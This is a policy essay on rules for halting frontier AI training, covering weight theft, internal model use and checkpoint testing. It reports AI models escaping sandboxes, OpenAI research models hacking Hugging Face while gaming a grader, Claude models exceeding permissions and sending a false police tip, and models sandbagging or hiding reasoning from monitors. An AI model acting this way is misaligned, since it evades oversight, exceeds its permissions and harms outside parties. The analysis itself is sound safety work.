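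Other tests give mixed evidence on how well strong defences would hold. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". But OpenAI reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to keep a program away from the rest of the computer. Developers also use sandboxes to contain models. The best defences probably still stop these models in some settings, but a developer shouldn't rely on any single barrier.

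There is less evidence on inclination, and it is harder to interpret. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting but forbidden targets around them, to see whether the models would attack those targets instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests, and the more capable Astra never did, so a more capable model does not necessarily behave worse. Later that month, however, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, which found that Astra carried out these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or suppliers that the target trusts.

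These results don't strictly contradict each other, since the tests put the models in different situations. But they show that a perfect score in one setting can't establish that a model is safe in another. Neither test measured whether a model would try to take its own weights, and the evidence on that is poor. Escape by the model looks like a less immediate danger than theft, but models are getting better at breaking into networks so quickly that a developer would be unwise to rely on a model not trying to escape.

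If a model did escape, recovery might be extremely difficult. Barnett mentions a RAND study of last-resort measures against a model that has spread, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and an attempt to shut down the global internet, and says that even these might not be enough. This applies only to a dangerous model that can keep itself running. One that could not pay for its chips would be a much smaller problem.

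The AISI results may matter more for theft by people, because a human thief already wants to steal the model and needs only the ability. RAND's levels assume that a criminal gang is less skilled than an intelligence agency. If a gang can get a skilled attacker's abilities for a few hundred dollars of computing, a company's SL3 defences may no longer stop the attackers they were meant to stop. Defenders can use the same models, but Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely. Martin also notes that nobody had yet observed a corresponding rise in attacks.

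### Could a company lock the model away?

Defenders of deployment bans can reasonably reply that if a ban covers both release and internal use, no customers or employees will be using the finished model, so it doesn't need to be online. The company could encrypt the weights, keep them on a few disconnected machines, and delete the other copies. RAND's most pessimistic finding concerned models that interact with the internet, which a model in storage doesn't do.

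Even when a model is in use, the company could physically limit how fast data can leave the building. RAND lists this among the measures worth starting early. At one megabit per second, a terabyte would take about 93 days to get out, which gives the security team a good chance of noticing. Even if the thief compressed the data tenfold, the transfer would take about nine days.

So finishing a dangerous model doesn't guarantee that it will get out, but keeping it secure requires a lot from the company. The company has to protect the weights during the rest of the training run, when copies are spread over thousands of chips, as well as in storage. It has to trust the people who hold the encryption keys. And it has to keep paying to guard a model that the law forbids it to use, although *AI Security Priorities* argues that the market already gives companies too little reason to pay for this level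 of protection.

A stored model also has to stay secure for as long as it is kept. Suppose, for illustration, that a thief has a 5% chance of stealing it each year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one theft within *n* years is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 23% after five years. Five years is roughly the period that matters most if rivals are catching up at the rates Barnett cites. A company at SL5 might reduce the annual chance far below 5%, but today's companies aren't at SL5, and attackers are improving.

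The theft argument therefore supports a somewhat different trigger from the usual one. On this argument, further training is dangerous when a capable model is combined with inadequate security. A regulator could test both and halt the run only if the company's security were too weak for what the model can do, much as G42 said it would pause development if it couldn't protect the weights. The developer could then resume by improving its security, without making the model less capable. The halt would last for several years, though, if nobody could build adequate security sooner.

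### What a thief would get from a half-trained model

Halting a run doesn't by itself make the existing weights harder to steal. A half-trained model normally has as many weights as the finished one, so the file is about as easy to copy and the model needs the same few chips to run. After a halt, the developer no longer needs a copy on every group of training chips and can move the last checkpoint into guarded storage, which leaves fewer places to steal it from. The developer could take the same precautions with a finished model.

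The difference is how much the stolen model can do, and AISI's tests of two versions of Claude Mythos Preview offer a small clue. The earlier version completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and a newer checkpoint in six, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer one also solved an industrial-control range that no earlier model had passed, succeeding in three of ten attempts. An earlier checkpoint can evidently have much of a later one's ability and still lack some of the most dangerous parts. But ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison, and both versions were far more than half-trained.

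In the invented run from the first section, a halt on day 50 prevents only the danger that days 51 to 100 would have added. That could be a lot if the model is improving quickly, or very little if it could already do serious harm when it reached the threshold.

A thief might also try to finish the training, but would then have to pay for the rest of the run, which someone who stole finished weights would not. At $10 million a day, the 50 days left after a day-50 checkpoint would cost about $500 million. The thief would also need a very large cluster, which governments might notice, and much of the developer's know-how, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasons to think that know-how leaks more easily than weights. If the halt came on day 95, the remaining five days would cost only $50 million.

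Even that may overstate the protection, because a thief doesn't have to copy the developer's whole plan. Post-training was a small part of the Olmo 3 run, so a thief who stole that model at the end of pretraining would have avoided most of the work. A frontier model would probably need more work after pretraining. Either way, a halt early in pretraining leaves a thief with far more work than a halt just before the end of the run, but it has to rely on a test of a much less capable model.

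## What harm can a model do inside the company that trains it?

A model can do harm without anyone stealing it, because its developer's employees often use it long before customers do. OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model and released it to only a small group of cybersecurity partners.

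Staff or leaders could misuse the model, it could act harmfully without anyone telling it to, or the company could use it to build a more dangerous successor.

### Fewer safeguards and wider access

Before giving customers a model, a developer normally trains it to refuse harmful requests and adds content filters and usage limits. Researchers inside the company often use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies accept the added risk because the users are employees and an unrestricted model is more useful for research.

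An internal model can also have access to more of the company's systems than a public chatbot, which can't alter the company's software. An internal research model may be able to read private code, write experimental code, start training runs and use other AI models. Some employees can change its standing instructions, and companies may give it work they would never hand to outsiders, such as analysing detailed records of how their users behave.

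Outsiders see little of how a company uses its models internally. When a company releases a model, users, researchers, journalists and competitors examine it, and some publish what they find. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces no such findings, so regulators mostly learn what the company decides to tell them. They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data. Internal models also change continuously, because no customers depend on a stable version, so a safety review from March may describe a model that nobody is using by June.

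Internal use is safer than public release in some ways, because an employer knows who its staff are and can log what they do, while a public product serves millions of strangers, some of them criminals. But the worry is that each person, and each copy of the model, can do more damage inside the company.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggest judging internal use much as a detective judges a suspect. Their guide applies the same questions to models and to people.

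| | Harmful action by the model | Misuse by an insider |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Tests of hacking, AI research and hidden reasoning | Tests of how much the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, compared with public models |
| Motive | Tests that offer apparently unmonitored chances to misbehave; records of cheating | Background checks; records of security violations |
| Opportunity | The model's permissions; trials of whether monitors catch it | Number of people at each level of access; logging of their activity |

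Under one proposal, a company that starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally would write a report arguing that this use is safe. The company would update the report every three months, or within 14 days if new evidence undermines the argument.

The report only has to show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI and other tools. This standard is practical, but it loosens as public models become more dangerous. An internal model could then meet it by being no worse than a public model that is already causing harm.

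Arguments that a model lacks the means to do harm are the most likely to become outdated. For hacking, they are largely outdated already, because GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network in every attempt. Arguments that a model lacks the opportunity hold up better if the company regularly has people or models try to defeat its controls. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments that a model lacks the motive to become the most important eventually. This is a concern because motive is the hardest of the three to measure and models sometimes fake good behaviour.

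Anthropic already does a version of this. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview, it ran a 24-hour review that included checks for whether the model deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities. A one-day review is better than none, but it is short compared with the six weeks of internal use that followed.

### Misuse by staff or leaders

An employee with enough access could use an internal model to plan a cyberattack or help develop a biological weapon, and a helpful-only version would not refuse. Someone could also do slower damage by corrupting the data or code the company uses to train its next model. Anthropic acknowledged in a February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, that stopping sophisticated insiders would take more security than it had yet achieved.

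There appears to be no public case of an insider using an unreleased frontier model to cause large-scale harm. The argument is based on what insiders could do with their access, and companies have well-tried ways to limit that. They can restrict helpful-only models to the few people who need them, log every session and require a second person to approve sensitive operations.

Those measures work less well against a company's leaders, who decide who has access and may employ the people who read the logs. The misuse need not be criminal. Kwon and Casper describe a company that uses a highly capable model to target its users' emotional responses and social connections and so make its product more engaging. Nobody outside the company would know the model was being used this way. The best protection is probably an outside inspector or an employee who is willing to speak up. A halt to training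 provides neither and leaves the leaders with the last checkpoint.

### What happened at Hugging Face

There is much better evidence that models act harmfully without instructions. The most serious public case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI began reinforcement learning on this and several other research models in May and June, and in July it was running cybersecurity tests on the model with reduced safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that only one of the two models was still unreleased at the time.

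During the tests, copies of the research model got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and began working together. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

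The copies were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the copies discussed with one another. Many had found the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face for days, because they had inferred from public documents that the grader would also check their method. OpenAI's grader didn't, so continuing the attack gained them nothing. Nolan reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that Redwood Research, an outside group that helped to investigate, described the behaviour as score-seeking rather than a long-term scheme. That is reassuring about the model's aims but not about the risk, because strong hacking skills, an impossible task and poor supervision were evidently enough to lead a model to attack another company, even without the goal of gaining freedom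 or power.

The trouble had started during training. On 12 May, one copy left a message asking others for a missing file, and two weeks later a copy gained internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI later reviewed a run that had contributed to the research model and found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common as the run went on, and that training had then reinforced the cheating.

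For a stop-if-fails rule, this trend is more important than the attack. It is a real example of further training making a model's behavior worse, and a well-chosen alignment evaluation partway through might have caught it. However, OpenAI found the trend with monitors it had improved after the attack, when it knew what to look for. A regulator writing the test in April would not have had that advantage. The attack also took place during a capability evaluation. A stop-if-fails rule would require more of these evaluations, so it would have to set standards for containing the model during tests as well as for passing them.

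OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July did not know how far it went. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's alert came three days later, and it took another day to connect the two. If the models had stayed within OpenAI's network, outsiders might never have heard about the activity.

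### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to the real internet. One case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found nothing else as severe.

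Unlike in the Hugging Face case, a human mistake turned a simulated attack into a real one in these cases, but they still count against the models. Nolan reports that in a separate incident, during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 continued to believe it was in a simulation even after encountering evidence that it wasn't.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a larger group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that should have required a token or payment, and got around the limits on one of its own web tools. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the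 earlier break-ins.

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that this happened on 18 July, when Anthropic had the model invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The tip does not seem to have diverted police resources (Bonifacic, *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed it almost twelve weeks later.

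The public had already been using Haiku 4.5 for about nine months. Anthropic publishes a system card, a document describing a model and its safety tests, with each release, and the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* dates from October 2025. The mistake was letting the model act on real websites with a vague task, and neither a stop-if-fails rule nor a deployment ban would have prevented that. A rule about how companies use models internally, at any stage, would have helped.

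### Using the model to build its successor

An internal model can also do harm when it works as intended. If it speeds up AI research, the company reaches the next dangerous capability sooner, perhaps before anyone has worked out how to control it. The next model can then speed up research further. Kwon and Casper observe that internal use determines which products the public eventually gets, and when, but outsiders cannot examine the decisions involved.

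It is hard to say how much AI research models now do inside these companies, partly because companies measure different things. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overstate Claude's role. If the company used the same method throughout, the rise is more informative than the level, because a constant bias would have inflated both figures.

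Leading research requires much more capability than writing code. Kwon and Casper's January 2026 paper cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI was already producing about 90% of the company's code. A month later, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude still led almost none of the company's research.

Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account in October, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capability had risen with no significant speed-up. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But by late November, in an interview reported by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's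 leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

The two companies' figures conflict less than they seem to, because the share of work that a model leads doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. Suppose Claude took over 26% of a fixed amount of research without using any human time, and people did the remaining 74% at their usual pace. The work would finish about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real gain could be smaller, because supervision takes time and experiments must wait for chips, or larger, if the model also speeds up the work people still lead. A model could therefore easily lead a large share of a company's research while the company's rate of progress changes little.

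Delaney and colleagues suggest better measures. A company could report how much computing power it uses for experiments designed and coded by AI compared with those designed and coded by people, or how much it spends on running models for research compared with researchers' salaries. It could also give matched projects to people alone, models alone and mixed teams, and compare the results. This third measure would provide the most convincing evidence but would also be the most expensive.

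A misaligned model that a company relies on for research could also interfere with later models. Delaney and colleagues list ways this could happen, such as the model corrupting the training data it helps produce or the graders that score its successors. Such changes could be hard to detect and could build up over several generations. This danger is still theoretical, but AI-led research is already increasing.

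### Where a ban on release may lead

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reports that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some staff think the companies should stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use, while others question whether to train new ones at all.

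Keeping the models internal is roughly what a narrow deployment ban would require. This would stop customers from misusing the models and rivals from training their own on the answers. But it would leave the strongest AI in the world with a few companies, whose staff would use it with fewer safeguards than customers get and with almost nobody watching. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

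A ban on release might also do little to discourage a company from training a dangerous model, because a model can be very valuable even if it has no customers. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A company can publish a proof, patent a drug or sell software that its model produced without giving anyone else access to the model. Delaney and colleagues add that companies may prefer to withhold models that speed up AI research, since selling them would help competitors. Such companies would be reluctant to release these models even without a ban.

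The companies may still decide against internal use. Mills's sources describe a debate, and OpenAI and Anthropic both say that safety may slow them down. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

### Restricting internal use instead

If the danger comes from how a company uses a model, the law could restrict that use and let training continue. For example, a regulator could require the same safeguards inside the company as outside it, keep internal models off the internet, limit what they can change, or forbid their use in AI research. The strictest rule would ban internal use completely.

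The incidents offer some support for this approach. OpenAI later reran the kind of test that led to the Hugging Face attack, but with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT product. The model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face's systems. So ordinary precautions that the company already had, or could have built, might well have prevented the worst of the harm.

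Besides temporarily pausing some training, both companies have since tightened their rules. Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system Anthropic built to detect when a model tries to escape a test environment, block the action before it takes effect and alert a person. OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever it evaluates a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or trains one with RL and tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the training or evaluation if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

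These results come from the companies themselves, and OpenAI estimated how well its defences would work against an attack it had already studied in detail. The next attack may be different. Monitoring also depends on models writing down what they are really doing, and Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a misleading version for the monitors. Delaney and colleagues mention that Anthropic unintentionally trained models on the content of their reasoning at least twice, which could teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning.

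Enforcement would also be difficult. From outside the company, a regulator would find it much harder to check whether an engineer has asked a forbidden model to improve some code than whether a large training run is under way. The regulator would probably need inspectors inside the company, as nuclear regulators have, or access to the company's logs.

Restricting use also overlaps with restricting training. During reinforcement learning, models often act on real computers with real software, and OpenAI's research model first reached the internet without permission while it was still in training. A law that restricted internal use but exempted training would not have covered this incident. The restrictions would therefore have to cover training environments too. If a developer could not make those environments secure enough for the model it was training, it would have to stop the run until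 it could.

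## Can a model be tested before its training is finished?

Developers can test an unfinished model because every checkpoint is a working model, and several developers already do. Interpreting the result is harder. A test on day 50 of the hypothetical 100-day run measures the model as it is that day, after whatever preparation the testers had time for, but a regulator also needs to know what the model will be able to do on day 100.

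### How to test a checkpoint

Engineers load a copy of a checkpoint onto separate machines, and training can carry on while testers work on it.

Testers first give the copy some brief extra training. A model partway through pretraining has learned to continue text. It may have learned a lot about hacking and still fail a hacking task because it doesn't follow the instructions or use the tools. The minimum under Anthropic's 2025 policy, one of those in METR's comparison, was to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.

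Testers also build scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it run programs, keep notes and try again after a mistake. Microsoft's policy suggests linking several copies of the model and connecting them to whichever tools improve performance most. All of this is elicitation, and it can greatly change the result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first could exploit only 5% of a set of common memory flaws. With better scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

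That example is old, and developers now train models to use tools, so a finished model probably depends less on clever scaffolding. But an unfinished model may not have had that training yet, so testing a checkpoint in 2026 may pose much the same problem as testing a finished model did in 2024.

The result of a test also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a checkpoint can carry out a certain attack in 6% of attempts. Testers who try ten times have a 54% chance of seeing no success (0.94¹⁰), while an attacker who tries 100 times is almost certain to succeed at least once. If a rule specifies the tasks but not the number of attempts, a developer could pass by making only a few.

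Testing some abilities requires trials with people, which are slow to organise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes a trial of whether the model could help people plan a catastrophic biological attack. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and someone skilled at using language models, wrote plans that outside specialists graded. Anthropic ran the trial on an earlier helpful-only version of the model. It didn't compare that version directly with the finished model but expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. So companies already rely on tests of earlier checkpoints, at least late in development, and have to assume that the results carry over to the finished model.

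Reaching a verdict can take longer than running the tests. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said that after a few days of tests the company could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI confirmed that level 25 days later, after further evaluations. At that pace, testers who first saw signs of danger on day 50 of the invented run would not be sure until day 75. If training continued in the meantime, the halt would come 25 days late. A rule could stop the run as soon as testers can't rule out the danger, but it would then stop more harmless runs.

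### Time, compute or progress

A law can schedule tests by the calendar, the amount of computation, the model's measured progress or the stage of development. Company policies have used all four.

| What sets off a test | Example from a company policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Microsoft: at least every six months | A whole run can fit between two tests |
| Compute | Anthropic in 2025: a fourfold rise in effective compute | Some gains need little compute |
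| Progress | Magic: 50% on a coding benchmark at the end of a run | The benchmark may not track the danger |
| Stage | Google DeepMind: for example, after pretraining or post-training | No test interrupts a stage |

Time is the easiest trigger to enforce, because an inspector only has to check dates. But the interval has to suit the length of the run. A six-month interval alone could miss a 100-day run entirely. Microsoft tests at least every six months, mainly to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, and it also tests during pretraining.

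Compute triggers adjust to the size of the run, but they can leave long gaps near its end. "Effective compute" counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation. Suppose a 100-day run uses the same amount of effective compute each day, and four times as much in total as the last model the company fully tested. A fourfold trigger would call for a test only on day 100, too late to interrupt training. A twofold trigger would call for one on day 50 and another on day 100. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers suggested testing at every two- to fourfold increase, according to Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”*.

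Compute is also becoming a worse guide to a model's ability. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without major new training runs, so it added automated tests that it could run more frequently.

Progress triggers are the most attractive in principle because they are based directly on what the model can do. The developer runs quick benchmarks throughout training and orders a thorough test when scores jump. Under G42's policy, if a G42 model scores lower on the relevant benchmarks than another company's model that is definitely below the danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. This saves work for companies behind the frontier, but a company at the frontier has no stronger model to compare with.

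Some policies tie testing to when a model is used rather than when it is trained. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, and an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analysed. These deadlines are suitable for keeping the public informed but not for a stop-if-fails rule, because a model that staff aren't yet using could finish training without triggering either. In practice, Anthropic tests several snapshots during training and takes the trend into account, and OpenAI's policy allows the company to choose a checkpoint to test if it forecasts severe risk during development.

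A sensible law would probably set a maximum number of days between tests and require an extra test whenever benchmark scores jump. It would also require a test before RL begins and at intervals during it, since RL can change a model's behaviour quickly.

### What developers can forecast

If developers could predict a model's abilities well enough, a regulator could act before the dangerous ones appeared. Developers can predict some things, including a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss tends to fall along a smooth curve during training. According to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss from runs that each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It also predicted how many of a set of programming problems the model would solve, using runs with at most a thousandth of that computation.

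A regulator can't tell from a forecast of a model's loss whether the model can break into a company. Long tasks are especially hard to forecast because small errors compound. The UK AI Security Institute's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps. If each step in an attack of that length succeeds independently and one failure ruins the attempt, the chance of success is the product of the 32 steps' probabilities.

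| Success rate on each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 97% | 38% |
| 99% | 72% |

A forecaster who expected 90% reliability at each step, when the actual figure was 97%, would badly underestimate the model's chance of completing the attack. Real models can recover from mistakes, so the exact relationship is different, but a small error in predicting per-step reliability can still cause a large error in predicting whether the whole attack succeeds.

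Overall trends in capability are easier to follow than particular abilities. Anthropic tracks a combined capability score over time, and Mythos 5 departed from the historical trend by about as much as Mythos Preview had. Even a perfect forecast of this score would not show whether the next gain will be in writing software or in designing a pathogen.

Companies therefore look for precursors, meaning weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. In the invented run, if the precursor appears on day 40 and the dangerous ability on day 60, the day-50 test gives ten days' warning. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. First, the tests can be too far apart. If the precursor appears on day 52 and the dangerous ability on day 70, the day-50 test finds nothing and the day-75 test comes too late. More frequent tests would solve that. Second, both abilities can appear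 together, say on day 60, perhaps because one underlying improvement produced them. Even frequent tests would then find the dangerous ability only after it appeared, though soon after.

A partial remedy is to set the threshold low enough to leave a margin. Barnett and Thiergart recommend "conservative red lines", which would require a developer to halt well before it would have to if tests were perfectly reliable. They admit that nobody knows exactly how conservative the lines need to be.

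### What later training and tools can change

Passing a test on day 50 is least informative about abilities that come from RL. If the invented run resembled Olmo 3, the model would still be in pretraining on day 50, and nobody would yet have trained it to pursue a task for hours. Testers can give the copy a small amount of RL, but the results will probably understate what the full amount would do. This also uses computing power and, to a limited extent, creates the more capable model that the test is meant to give early warning of. The copy therefore needs as much protection as the main run.

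Long tasks can also bring out behaviour that shorter tests don't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running work. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Testers would have had an even smaller chance of finding the problem in a half-trained version, which might not have persisted with a task long enough to show it.

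New tools can make an old test result obsolete without further training, as the GPT-4 Turbo example shows, so a pass needs an expiry date. Testers should also record the tools, number of attempts and computing power they allowed, so that later testers can tell when conditions have changed.

### What a pass proves, and what a fail proves

A model fails a capability evaluation when it completes a dangerous task, and this is strong evidence because it sets a lower bound on the model's abilities. A pass is much weaker evidence, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may just not have managed to bring it out. Barnett and Thiergart argue that current methods cannot establish an upper bound on a model's abilities at all.

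A regulator who treats a pass as evidence that the present model is safe must assume that the testers thought of the important threats, chose tasks that stand in well for the real ones, and elicited the relevant abilities. Allowing further training requires more assumptions, chiefly that precursors to dangerous abilities exist and that testers will notice them in time. *Declare and Justify* (2024), an earlier paper by the same authors, lists three assumptions for existing models and seven for future ones. It says that regulation should require developers to state and defend these assumptions, and that development should halt if a test reveals unacceptable danger or if the developer can't adequately justify the assumptions.

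Under the second ground for halting, a weak test is a reason to stop, so the developer has to make a case for going on, much as it would under an approval rule. This closes the biggest loophole in stop-if-fails rules, which is that a developer benefits from testing badly.

The proposal may also halt much AI development. If nobody can establish an upper bound on a model's abilities, a strict regulator could find the assumptions unjustified in almost every frontier training run, and the proposal would then work more like a moratorium than a test. Someone who thinks the danger is very large may welcome that, but a legislator who doesn't would have to accept a lower standard of justification, such as evidence that independent testers with full access to the model tried hard to elicit dangerous abilities and failed.

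Testing can be less thorough when the concern is misuse than when it is a model acting on its own. To rule out misuse, testers need only be better than attackers at drawing out what the model can do. They have some advantages, such as access to helpful-only versions and permission to fine-tune them, but these disappear if attackers steal the weights. A misaligned model, by contrast, might use abilities that no human tester has found.

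A fail can be misleading too. The test tasks may be easier than real attacks, or the model may have seen the answers in its training data. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a replacement from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which supported the first result.

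Anthropic had a harder case in September. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the helpful-only version scored within the range that the company associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between strong models, and because the targets were simulated people. That reading is reasonable, but a stop-if-fails rule is much weaker if a company may decide after the fact that a failed test was a bad test. Barnett and Thiergart warned that developers would face pressure to make this argument. The law could let a developer appeal a result to an outside auditor while the training run stays halted.

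### Models that recognise tests

A test also misleads if the model recognises it and behaves differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. Their results imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one of each, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, and people about 92%.

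That model is now old, and newer ones seem to be better at recognising tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. Patterns of activity inside the model's network also largely distinguished tests from real use. So far, Anthropic has found that this awareness has only modest effects on Sonnet 5's behaviour. Anthropic also found significant rates of test awareness in Mythos 5, which didn't always mention it. Testers who only read a model's written reasoning will therefore miss some cases.

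A model that recognises a test may still answer honestly. Sandbagging, when a model deliberately performs below its ability, would undermine a stop-if-fails rule, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that models recognise tests. Anthropic saw some tendency in the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 to consider refusing or to underperform on a small fraction of harmful or potentially harmful biology tasks, and judged that this didn't significantly affect its conclusions. It found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use. But Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected, which the company took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

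Testing a model early might help reveal abilities it would later hide. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's awareness of being graded increased during training. If awareness of safety tests grows in the same way, an earlier checkpoint would be less likely to hide what it can do. It would also be less able to do anything dangerous. A developer could compare checkpoints and investigate any dangerous ability that seemed to decline while related abilities improved.

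Testers can also fine-tune a model on correct answers, which makes it harder for the model to underperform. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only where people have correct answers to train on, such as known security flaws. Fine-tuning can't reveal an attack method that no one has thought of.

### How often would the rule be wrong?

Even a good test misses some dangerous runs and halts some harmless ones. To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose that 10% of frontier runs would produce a dangerous model, and that the whole schedule of tests catches 80% of those runs but wrongly fails 10% of the harmless ones.

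Suppose 100 of 1,000 training runs are dangerous, and the tests halt 80 of these along with 90 of the 900 harmless runs. Only 80 of the 170 halts, about 47%, are justified, so a test that is right most of the time can still be wrong in more than half of the cases where it halts a run. Of the 830 runs that pass, 20 are dangerous. A pass therefore cuts the chance of danger from 10% to about 2.4%, which is useful but doesn't make the model safe.

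If only 1% of runs were dangerous, the same tests would halt 8 dangerous runs and 99 harmless ones, so about 93% of halts would be mistakes. The rule works better when dangerous runs are more common, which is some reason to apply it only to the most capable models.

Sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test, would make the tests less reliable. If a fifth of the dangerous models that would otherwise fail did this, the tests would catch 64 dangerous runs instead of 80. Repeating the tests wouldn't fix the problem, because a model that hid its abilities on day 25 could do so again on days 50 and 75.

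A stricter threshold halts a run at a lower level of ability, so it stops more of the dangerous runs but also more of the harmless ones. The table shows what might happen in 1,000 runs, 100 of them dangerous.

| Threshold | Dangerous runs halted | Harmless runs halted | Share of halts that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser (catches 60%, 3% false alarms) | 60 | 27 | 69% |
| Original (catches 80%, 10% false alarms) | 80 | 90 | 47% |
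| Stricter (catches 95%, 25% false alarms) | 95 | 225 | 30% |

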